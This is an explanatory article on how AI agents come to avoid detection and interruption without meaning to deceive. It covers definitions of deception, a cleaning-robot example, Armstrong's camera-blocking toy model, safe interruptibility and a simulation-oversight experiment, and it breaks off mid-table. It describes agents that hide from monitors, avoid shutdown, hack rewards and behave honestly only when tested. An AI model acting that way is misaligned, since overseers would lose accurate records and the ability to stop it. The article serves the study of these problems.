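# Detection avoidance in AI agents without intent to deceive

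## What counts as avoiding detection, and what counts as deceiving

Detection avoidance is any behaviour that makes people or programs less likely to notice or stop what an AI agent is doing, whatever the cause of that behaviour. An agent is a program that acts over many steps, such as a robot's controller or a language model that operates a computer. A monitor is a person or program that watches the agent and flags, penalises or stops some of its actions. An agent may avoid detection because it is trying to mislead its monitor. It may also do so because training strengthens whatever earns reward, and a monitor that keeps stopping conspicuous actions leaves the inconspicuous ones to finish and earn reward.

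Suppose a robot cleans an office building at night, and a guard downstairs presses a stop button whenever he hears it. Researchers call it an interruption when an overseer stops an agent, or replaces its action, before it finishes. The robot keeps learning from its shifts, and some weeks later it makes less noise. Has it deceived the guard?

That depends partly on why he pressed the button. If he objected to the noise itself, because people sleep next door, then the robot has learned what he meant to teach it and he has no false belief. But if he was listening for noise as a sign that the robot was knocking over furniture, and it now knocks over only furniture that stands on carpet, where it lands quietly, he will wrongly conclude that it has stopped knocking things over.

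Whether the robot is deceiving the guard also depends on how it came to be quiet. The owner may have tried twenty robots and kept the quiet ones. The robot may have learned by repetition that slow turns get it to the end of a shift, or worked out beforehand that a crash brings a halt. Or it may have reasoned that a guard who hears nothing will believe that all is well, and kept quiet to create that belief. The sound level could be the same in every case, but only in the last does the robot act to give the guard a false belief. That is deliberate deception, also called strategic or tactical deception. The others are instrumental stealth, which is detection avoidance that exists because unnoticed actions earned more or survived more often, with no aim of giving anyone a false belief.

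### How reward shapes an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of worked examples. At each step the agent is in a state, which for the robot might be its position, battery charge and floor type. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 for each room the robot finishes. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or given, by which it picks an action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the policy as a mapping π(u | x) from states x to actions u.

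Training favours policies with a high return, which is the total reward an agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) gives the return from step t onwards as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each later step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it is eleven steps away. Many algorithms therefore work mainly by estimating the value of a state, which is the return an agent can expect from there. A corridor may give no reward and still have a high value because it leads to ten dirty rooms. A stop button can therefore lower the agent's return even if nobody attaches a penalty to it, since a robot halted in the corridor misses the rewards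 from the ten rooms.

A model-free agent learns by trial and error, and may store only an estimate of the return from each action in each state. When shifts that include a fast turn on the tiles keep ending early, the estimate for fast turns on tiles drops and the robot makes fewer of them. The estimate doesn't represent a guard, or even noise. A model-based agent has or learns a model of its environment, which it uses to predict the state that will follow each action and to plan. If that model includes the button, the robot can keep quiet on its first night, before it has ever been interrupted.

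An agent can avoid detection by planning, rather than by trial and error, without deceiving anyone. The robot's model may include only the fact that a loud sound on the third floor precedes a halt. A robot that plans with such a model treats the guard as it would a tripwire. To deceive him deliberately, it would also have to predict what he will believe and choose its action because of that prediction.

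### Three levels of deception

Researchers studying animal behaviour faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale for animals, introduced by Mitchell and Thompson in 1986, for use with machines.

Passive deception is the lowest level, and the stick insect is the standard example. Its body fools predators, but the insect does nothing to cause this and cannot stop it. Smith and colleagues' machine example is the generator in a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to make images that a second program cannot tell from real ones. The generator "tricks" the second program all the time because training shaped it that way, and it does not decide to do so on any particular occasion.

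Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but instinct or habit is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. The owner forms a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably another example, since it seems to be carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Mitchell separated innate responses from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues merge them because the distinction has no clear counterpart in a language model, where all behaviour could be called either reflex or conditioning.

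Tactical deception, which Smith and colleagues also call complex deception, is action taken because of its effect on someone else's mental state. A poker player bluffs so that her opponent will think she has a better hand and fold, and she would play differently if she thought differently about the opponent. Researchers have documented sophisticated social deception in primates and in corvids, the crow family. In AI, Smith and colleagues worry about a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it has reasoned that a poor score makes its release more likely.

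Most instrumental stealth sits at the conditioned level. Like the dog, the cleaning robot that learned by repetition does more of something because it kept leading to a good result. If the owner simply kept the robots with soft wheels, their quietness is passive, like the insect's shape. The planner that treats the guard as a tripwire fits the scale less well. It is more flexible than an agent acting from habit, but it takes no account of anyone's mind, so its behavior is not tactical deception by the criterion that Smith and colleagues use. It counts as instrumental stealth, though an onlooker could easily mistake it for tactical deception.

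Real systems can be hard to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The researchers had deliberately biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which passed the information to the second copy without triggering the penalty. The model may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have written harshly about some people by reflex, with no further awareness of why. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but say that settling the question would take further investigation, for instance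 of how the behaviour changes with circumstances.

### Definitions that require an intention

The scale sorts behaviour by its cause and leaves open which levels count as deception. Philosophers usually say that deceiving requires an intention. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), by James Edwin Mahon, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has inadvertently deceived him. Many others say that she has only misled him, and on their view a robot that learned to be quiet by trial and error cannot have deceived anyone.

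Silence would also be hard to call deception even if the robot did intend to deceive the guard, because the traditional definition requires that the victim end up with a false belief. Someone who hides a section of the newspaper to keep a friend from reading about an earthquake keeps the friend ignorant without causing a false belief. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted such cases as "negative deception" in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that they are not deception at all, since the victim has neither gained a false belief nor kept one.

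So whether the guard ends up with a false belief depends largely on what he infers from the silence. If he is reading a magazine and never thinks about the third floor, the robot has only kept him uninformed. If he is listening to check on it, he will conclude from the silence that nothing is wrong. Most monitors of AI systems are like the listening guard. Their job is to flag or clear, and people treat the absence of a flag as a finding that nothing is wrong, so an agent that evades them usually creates a false belief as well as a gap in the record.

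Another question is what would count as an intention in a machine. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. This works fairly well for animals, because they mostly want to feed, flee, fight and mate. With language models, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt. The beliefs shift with the wording of a prompt, and the models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

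We can't infer a model's goal from its training objective. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model's goal is to reduce its training loss (the error score that training drives down) to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. That may be true in a sense, but no animal thinks about its genetic fitness. Similarly, a robot that earned reward by being quiet need not have any aim concerning reward, let alone the guard.

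### Definitions that require only an effect

Biologists cannot ask animals what they intend, and many define deception without mentioning minds. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, start from Mitchell's 1986 definition, under which deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y from a signaller and responds in a way that would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. For example, an animal gives an alarm call and its neighbours flee, but there is no predator. Mitchell recognised that this definition also covers a caller that made an honest mistake. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add that the response must benefit the signaller, with benefit measured as evolutionary fitness. They follow earlier usage in calling the result functional deception, as opposed to intentional deception. Whether the caller can form an intention makes no difference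 to their analysis, because the harms and benefits of a false alarm are the same either way.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applies this definition to AI almost unchanged. Benefit is easier to measure in AI systems because their designers know the reward or loss function. An untrue output that brings the system no benefit counts as an error rather than deception. The definition leaves out intent because intent is hard to ascribe to existing systems and may stay hard to ascribe to later ones. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also adopts an intent-free definition, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models at all.

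*Alignment of Language Agents* changes Searcy and Nowicki's definition so that withholding a signal can count as deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded withholding. They reasoned that rivals in a fight owe each other no information, and that even an animal that calls its companions to large finds of food but stays silent about small ones has broken no convention. But everyone expects an AI system and the people it works for to cooperate, and silence can breach that expectation. Under the changed definition, the quiet robot is deceptive when it damages the carpet-side furniture. The guard hears nothing and leaves the button alone, which would be the right response if there were no damage, and the robot collects reward for the rest of its shift. A robot that cleans quietly and damages nothing is not deceptive, because what the guard infers is true.

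Benefit may be the wrong way to separate deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, point out that people tell white lies at their own expense, and these are still lies. They propose that a state or trait is deceptive when its function is to misinform someone or keep them from acquiring a piece of information, and it succeeds. A trait's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Their account doesn't require a signal, so it includes animals that pass for twigs or seaweed. For that reason, Krstić (2023), in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, prefers both this account and his own analysis of deception as manipulation to signal-based accounts.

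On this account, whether the robot's slow turns are deceptive depends on why training kept them. If training kept them because they save battery, the guard's ignorance is a by-product. If training kept them because the guard could not hear them, their function is to keep him uninformed, and they are deceptive in Artiga and Paternotte's sense even though the robot has no thought of him. Instrumental stealth has that function almost by definition.

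A drawback of functional definitions is that they can be very broad. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, allows the deceived party to be an automatic evaluation system. Some reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want, then counts as signalling to the reward function. The survey's example is an agent that exploited a scoring flaw in a boat-racing game, but it is unclear what belief a scoring rule could hold. The survey's formal definition also does not require intention, but it does require the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have no belief on the matter.

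The same robot therefore counts as deceptive under one family of definitions but not the other, even when all the facts about it are agreed. When researchers report that a system "deceived" its monitor in the functional sense, they have shown that the monitor was wrong and that the system gained by it. This is useful to know, but it is not evidence that the system aimed to mislead.

### Why the difference matters for risk

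Both kinds of avoidance do the same immediate damage to the person relying on the monitor. The furniture is broken, the log records no incident, and the detection rate (the share of bad cases that the monitor catches) is lower than anyone thinks. It would be a serious mistake for an engineer to dismiss avoidance because there was no intent to deceive.

The difference between a habit of quietness and deliberate deception shows when the monitoring changes. Suppose the owner replaces the guard with a camera. A robot with only the habit will keep knocking things over quietly, in view of the camera. If it is still learning and the camera operator also has a stop button, it may eventually learn to stay out of view, but only through interruptions, and the owner learns something from each one. A deliberate deceiver that understands cameras could adjust before the first recording. It might even make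 a little noise for a listening guard because it has reasoned that he would find total silence odd.

Smith and colleagues use flattery to explain why the distinction matters in practice. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, which misleads people and can do harm, but developers can measure flattery in a model's answers and probably train much of it away with ordinary methods. A model that is deceiving strategically and knows it is being tested might work against those same measurements. They also see no reason to assume that reflexive deception, such as flattery, and strategic deception have much in common inside a model, so evidence about one may not apply to the other, and a detector that works well on one could miss the other.

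The camera example makes the line look sharper than it is. A habit that an agent learned under many different monitors may depend on cues that new monitors share, in which case it will transfer without any reasoning. A tripwire-style planner will also avoid the camera if its model of the world includes cameras. But it can't anticipate an observer's suspicions, so it has no reason to stage the little noise for the guard until it has learned from experience that silent nights bring him upstairs.

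## How interruption lowers the value of conspicuous actions

A stopped robot misses the rewards from the rest of its shift, so quiet work that leads to fewer stops can bring it more total reward than noisy work with a higher immediate reward.

### The value of work that may be cut short

Suppose an activity pays a reward r at every step until someone interrupts it, after which the agent earns nothing more. Each step carries the same chance h of interruption, and g is the discount factor. The agent collects r now. With probability 1 − h it is still running at the next step, where its prospects are the same as before. The value V of the activity is therefore

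V = r + g(1 − h)V

which rearranges to

V = r / (1 − g(1 − h))

With a discount factor of g = 0.99, suppose a noisy way of cleaning earns a reward of 1 per step and the guard interrupts it with probability 0.05 per step. Its value is 1 / 0.0595, or about 16.8. A quiet way is slower and earns only 0.5 per step, but the guard interrupts it with probability 0.001, so its value is 0.5 / 0.01099, or about 45.5. Without the guard, the values would be 100 and 50, and the robot would do better to clean noisily. The guard removes 83% of the value of noisy cleaning and 9% of the value of quiet cleaning.

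The quiet activity comes out ahead once it pays more than 0.01099 / 0.0595 of what the noisy one pays, which is about 18.5%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the agent values later rewards:

| Discount factor | Value of noisy activity (pays 1) | Value of quiet activity (pays 0.5) | Share of the noisy pay at which quiet breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 70% |
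| 0.99 | 16.8 | 45.5 | 18.5% |
| 0.999 | 19.6 | 250 | 3.9% |

A short-sighted agent gives little weight to the future reward it would lose if interrupted, so it chooses the action with the higher immediate reward. With these numbers, the preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.95.

The guard's beliefs affect h, because he presses the button when he thinks something is wrong. But the formula has no term for anyone's beliefs, and the agent only needs to respond to how often it is stopped. A faulty fuse that cut the power during 5% of noisy steps would have the same effect.

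The formula slightly modifies a standard idea. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that discounting by g is equivalent to a fixed chance of 1 − g that the process ends at each step. They add that this may be inaccurate where the chance of ending depends on the agent's state or actions. A guard who listens for noise makes that chance depend on the agent's actions, so each activity in effect has its own discount factor, 0.94 for the noisy one and 0.989 for the quiet one.

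Real overseers are less regular than the formula assumes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer who keeps a running total of everything it dislikes and is more likely to stop the agent as the total rises. One example is a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. The agent never sees the total and has to infer from the stops what the observer dislikes. The paper's method estimates how much the agent's behavior adds to the total and lowers the discount factor when a stop looks likely. On driving tasks and simple video games, it did better than several alternatives, including one that added a direct penalty for each stop.

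Engineers also use the loss of future reward as a training tool. *CaT* (2024) describes a way to train legged robots to respect limits on their movement by giving each violation a chance of ending all later reward. The chance grows with the size of the violation, so the robot can still learn to recover from small ones. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same method for catching tumbling objects. In both cases the training program calculates the chance from the size of the violation, so the robot can lower that chance only by violating the limits less. A guard who listens for crashes reacts to the noise a violation makes, so a robot can also lower its chance of being interrupted by making less noise.

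### Conditions for the effect

The formula favours quiet work only if interruption leaves the agent worse off. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an idealised agent with exact knowledge of its environment avoids guaranteed shutdown when rewards are never negative, and seeks it when they are all negative. The agent needs no explicit representation of being shut down, because shutdown has the same value as a state that gives zero reward forever. If the robot received a reward of −1 for each step of noisy cleaning and −0.5 for each step of quiet cleaning, noisy cleaning would be worth −16.8 and quiet cleaning −45.5, so the robot would do better to make noise until the guard ended its shift.

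Shutdown probably lowers an agent's reward under most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the best policies for a wide range of reward functions tend to avoid shutdown, roughly because an agent can do more if it keeps running.

The cost also depends on what follows the interruption. If the agent can expect a value W afterwards, the equation becomes

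V = r + g(1 − h)V + ghW

The simple formula sets W to zero. If the guard restarts the robot at once and the robot carries on as before, W equals V and h drops out of the formula. The noisy activity is worth 100 again, and the robot has no reason to be quiet. Some learning rules have a similar effect because they ignore interruptions.

The agent must also be able to affect how visible it is. If the guard presses the button at random in 5% of steps, whatever the robot does, noisy work is worth 16.8 and quiet work 8.4. The interruptions lower both values, but the robot gains nothing by keeping quiet.

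Finally, the conspicuous action must not be what the reward requires. If the robot earns reward only for running a loud floor polisher, silence is worth nothing and noise is still worth 16.8. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what can happen without such a reward. A supervisor steps in whenever a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground, which the lander can avoid by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. When trained only to avoid interventions, the lander stayed in the air because it earned nothing for landing. Their method also kept the lander close to an earlier policy that contained some knowledge of the task, and it landed.

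Avoidance can spread to actions that nobody objects to. Pronovost and colleagues point out that a policy that avoids every intervention must also avoid harmless actions that lead to states where an intervention is inevitable. For example, a cleaning robot might stay out of a carpeted corridor, where it has never made a sound, because the corridor leads only to rooms with tiled floors, where its noise would get it interrupted.

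### A robot, six boxes and a camera

*A toy model of the control problem* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gains by blocking its monitor's view. Jaan Tallinn had suggested a model that people could analyse without loaded concepts such as autonomy, consciousness and intentionality.

A robot moves around a grid with six boxes and a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want it to push one box into the hole and stop. They give it a reward of 1 if any boxes are in the hole when the task ends, no matter how many, and subtract a tiny penalty ε for every step. As a safeguard, a camera in the bottom left corner looks along the bottom row to the hole, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a box there.

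The flaw is that the reward for a box in the hole registers with a probability of only 0.99. If the robot delivers two boxes, it misses the reward only if both fail to register, so its chance of getting the reward rises to 1 − 0.01², or 0.9999. With all six boxes, the chance is 0.999999999999. The robot therefore has a slight reason to deliver more boxes than anyone wants, but the program will switch it off after the first.

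If the robot can predict the program's response, it has a better plan. It pushes one box into the bottom row, where the box blocks the camera's view, and then pushes the other five into the hole. Finally, it pushes in the box that was blocking the view. The camera now shows a box in the hole, and the program switches the robot off, as it would have after a single delivery. If the robot's model leaves out the camera and the program, the robot delivers one box, as the designers intended.

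Blocking the camera does not always pay. One box already gives the robot an expected reward of 0.99, so no plan can gain it more than another 0.01. If delivering two boxes behind a blocked camera takes n more steps than delivering one in plain view, the robot gains only if

nε < 0.9999 − 0.99 = 0.0099

With 20 extra steps, the robot gains from interfering with the camera only if ε, the penalty per step, is below about 0.0005. The third box raises the chance of reward by only about 0.0001 and the sixth by about 0.0000000001, so the robot would deliver all six only if ε were almost zero. Armstrong makes ε tiny, but a slightly larger value would make the robot stop at two boxes or leave the camera alone.

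Armstrong also describes a version with a much less independent agent. A simple machine pushes whichever box it is told to, and a second agent only names the box. The second agent names the box nearest the camera's line of sight, waits until that box blocks the view, and then names another. The machine goes to the new box and leaves the first one blocking the camera. Armstrong can easily imagine designers overlooking that the target could change halfway through a push, or noticing this and seeing no harm in it.

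### What the working versions showed

Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, which he presented in *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017). The grid is small and every action has a predictable result, so a computer can list every possible state and calculate the value of each action in each one. The calculation runs in rounds that each carry information about rewards one step further back, so the number of rounds measures how far ahead the robot can plan.

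At depth 0 the robot moves at random. At depth 3 it can foresee the cost of moving but not the reward for a delivery, so it crashes itself quickly to limit its losses, like the agents that seek shutdown when all their rewards are negative. At depth 6 it delivers one box and the camera triggers the shutdown. At depth 17 it blocks the camera and delivers two boxes, and at depth 20 it follows the most efficient plan, blocking the camera and delivering all the boxes.

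The reward is the same at every depth. Someone who tested the robot at depth 6 would see it do what its designers wanted, although a robot that looked further ahead could already find a better plan. The specific depths depend on the layout of this grid and do not apply to other systems. Armstrong writes that the robot starts to "deceive/conceal/manipulate" at depth 17, but the calculation does not show whether it intends to deceive.

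Armstrong also claimed that an agent without any model could learn to block the camera by trial and error. The writer Gwern and the programmer FeepingCreature tried this in *DQN agent in toy control problem*. A DQN, or deep Q-network, uses a neural network to estimate the return from each action, and it doesn't plan ahead. A 0.99 chance of reward made learning very slow, so they lowered it to 0.8, which raised the possible gain for extra boxes from 0.01 to 0.2. They reported that within 3,000 actions the agent seemed to have learned to deliver a box, and by 30,000 to push a box into the bottom row first. They added that the network was hard to interpret. Gwern's later page, *AI Risk Demos*, describes the result with less hedging. It says the agent gradually learned to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials, but doesn't give figures for how often the agent blocked it.

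There is good reason to doubt the stronger claim. A reader commenting on *Toy model of the AI control problem* recalled trying to get a demo, apparently this one, to deceive, and finding that the best move under its rules was to do what the humans wanted. The starting board supports this account. The robot begins directly above a box in the same column as the hole, so it can deliver that box in three moves, with an 80% chance of reward. Blocking the camera and delivering two boxes raises the chance to 96% but takes about eleven moves.

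If the shutdown were final, the longer plan would be better, worth about 0.90 against 0.78 at the program's discount factor of 0.99. But the program sets up a fresh board immediately after each shutdown, so the robot keeps collecting rewards and loses nothing by being interrupted. In nine moves, an obedient robot can finish three boards and expect a reward of 2.4. The published program also has a bug that gives the network the length of the list describing the board instead of the list itself, so the network receives no information about where the boxes are. Trial and error may well find Armstrong's plan under other rules, but this demonstration is poor evidence that it does.

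*Visualization of the AI Control Problem* (Sats, 2017) describes a related project that Tallinn also commissioned, at the University of Tartu. A robot earns 100 points for each of three boxes it delivers and loses 1 point for each move, and a simulated human switches it off after the first delivery. The robot can eliminate the human by entering its square. The other two boxes are worth 200 points, so eliminating the human raises the robot's score if it adds fewer than 200 moves in all, a far stronger incentive than Armstrong's 0.01. Sats found that the network's estimate of future reward jumped once the human was gone, but the network was still unfinished and the robot was not behaving particularly intelligently.

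### Was the reward simply wrong?

Readers of Armstrong's post objected that the designers had caused the problem themselves, since they wanted only one box and could have rewarded the first and penalized any more. The objection is correct in this model, because a penalty of 0.01 for each extra box would outweigh anything the robot could gain from a second. One reader suggested making the robot uncertain whether its first box had gone in, but another replied that a penalty for extra boxes would overwhelm such a small uncertainty too.

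Armstrong's example is deliberately simple, so the mistake is easy to see and to fix. In a harder task, the designers might not know which penalty was missing. They install a monitor partly because they do not fully trust the reward, so a safeguard that works only when the reward is right is of little use to them.

Interruption can also distort behaviour when the reward is correct. Suppose noisy cleaning is twice as useful as quiet cleaning and breaks nothing, but the guard mistakes the sound of the motor for crashes. Although the reward correctly ranks noisy cleaning higher, his interruptions make quiet cleaning more valuable to the robot.

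*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes an off-switch test in which the direct route to the goal crosses a tile with a 50% chance of freezing the agent. The direct route returns 42 if the agent gets through, while a detour to a button that disables the tile returns 38. If a frozen agent earns nothing, the direct route is worth 21 on average, and the detour is worth more whenever the chance of freezing is above about 9.5%. The test has no hidden penalty outside the agent's reward, although the designers count pressing the button as unsafe. They could add a penalty for pressing it, but would then need to think of every other way an agent might avoid being stopped.

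### Would someone notice first?

Another reader argued that somebody would see the robot learning to misbehave long before it could deliver all six boxes. This is a reasonable reply to the trial-and-error version, because a DQN would have to block the camera by accident, happen to deliver a second box, and repeat this many times before it learned to do so reliably. Anyone watching the whole grid could see these early attempts, but each successful attempt blocks the camera's view, so the designers would need another way to observe the training.

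An agent that plans may give no such warning. *AI Risk Demos* proposes replacing the DQN with a search through a model of the grid, which could find the strategy before the robot makes its first move. Gwern suggests that a search of about 1,000 simulated possibilities might usually find the behaviour the designers want, while a search of 10,000 might usually find the behaviour they do not want. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but Armstrong's animated robot already works this way. It computes its table of values in advance, so it is carrying out a finished plan the first time it blocks the camera.

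The planner needs an accurate model of the camera and of what the shutdown program will do. Armstrong's calculation has the rules of the grid built in. An agent that had to learn them might need to trigger a few shutdowns first, which would give the designers some warning.

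## Which learning methods learn to avoid interruption

An agent that loses reward when someone stops it learns to avoid interruption only if its learning rule counts that loss, and some common rules do not. If two robots worked under the same guard for the same rewards, one might learn to keep away from him while the other ignored him.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. The rewards correctly reflect that fetching is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximises reward will stay indoors. It does so without hiding anything, even though the worker never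 objected to the trips.

The problem arises because the robot's training treats the worker's help as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. During an interruption, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. The probability that it takes action a in state s is then

θI(s)πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a | s)

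Here π is the agent's own policy and πᴵᴺᵀ is the interruption policy. I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets where interruptions should happen, and θ caps the chance that they take effect.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupt it. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. The definition concerns the limit of endless training, and it lets θ, the probability that an attempted interruption takes effect, start below 1 and rise towards it. If a supervisor instead stopped the agent every time it entered a certain room, the agent could never learn how much reward the room offered.

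### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning by trial and error. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. After every step, they move one estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target. The Q-learning rule is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The target is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, whether or not the agent goes on to take that action. The Sarsa rule is

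Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that actually happens next. The name lists what the rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the cleaning robot has time for one more room. Cleaning the tiled room earns a reward of 10, but on half of the robot's visits, the guard overrides it and makes it wait there until the shift ends, which earns 0. Cleaning the carpeted room earns only 6, but the guard never overrides the robot there. Driving to either room earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

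Under Q-learning, driving to the tiled room is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, because the update uses the value of the best action there, cleaning, even on nights when the guard prevents it. The carpeted room is worth 5.4, so the robot keeps going to the tiled one. Under Sarsa, the target for the tiled room is 9 on half the nights and 0 on the others, so the estimate settles around 4.5 and the robot switches to the carpeted room. The Sarsa robot now works where the guard doesn't interfere, although neither table has an entry for him.

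Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Sarsa uses a similar choice. One course of action is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 if they occur at least half the time, while an uninterrupted alternative is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to take the alternative. Orseau and Armstrong also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, called Safe Sarsa, which draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced. In the cleaning example, the robot's own policy in the tiled room is to clean, so the target is 9 again.

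"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends its result on interruptibility to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. In the proof, the interruption button's reliability rises slowly, as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so after a million steps the button would still fail about 7% of the time.

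### Supervisors who inspect the agent

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions depend on the agent's situation. A supervisor might also examine the agent itself, for example by running it in a simulator before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory to such cases. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more item:

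P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The probability depends on the whole policy, so a supervisor can stop the agent in one state because of what the agent would do in another. The same model covers worn motors and other faults that make a robot deviate from its policy.

An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they interfere less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning method which favours this has an adversarial state incentive. Without seeking out such states, the agent can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. They say that a method which favours this has an adversarial policy incentive. An extreme example is a neural network whose structure makes it look easier to interpret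 than it is. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

The word "adversarial" does not imply that the agent knows it has an opponent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's diagram to show that the agent sees only the state when it decides, not what the supervisor will do to its decision.

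### Four objectives

Langlois and Everitt show that a method's incentives follow from the equation it is designed to satisfy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the equations they compare all lead to an optimal policy, so the choice is mainly a matter of convenience. When a supervisor can modify the agent's actions, the equations lead to different policies.

Reward maximisation searches for the policy with the highest total reward, without using knowledge of how the environment works. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well. The scores include the effects of every override, so this objective produces both incentives.

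Q-learning aims at Bellman optimality:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

R is the expected reward and E is an average over possible next states. P_A does not appear in the equation, so a supervisor does not change the solution. Langlois and Everitt consider this one of their more significant results. An agent that solves this equation has neither incentive, no matter how elaborate the supervisor's rule is.

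Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the next action under the current policy. When a supervisor can override the agent, "the next action" could mean the one the policy chose or the one actually taken. Langlois and Everitt call the corresponding values the virtual and empirical policy values. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, uses the chosen action, and it has no incentive to steer towards less supervised states or to make its policy pass inspection. Empirical Sarsa uses the action taken, so its estimates of later states include the effects of overrides there, which gives it an incentive to steer towards less supervised states. It has no incentive to make its policy pass inspection, because it picks its current action as if nobody would override it.

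The empirical version may never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with no stable policy, in which one action looks best as long as the policy sometimes chooses another. Once the policy always chooses that action, the supervisor starts replacing it with a worse one, and its value drops below that of an alternative.

### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

To compare the methods, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the supervisor tests the agent before trusting it. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. An abort ends the episode with a reward of −3.

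Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort. The supervisor does not check what the agent would do in reality.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for ten million steps per run. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The expected returns below follow from the environment's rules, and the honest policy is included for comparison.

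| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
| Honest policy (learned by none) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
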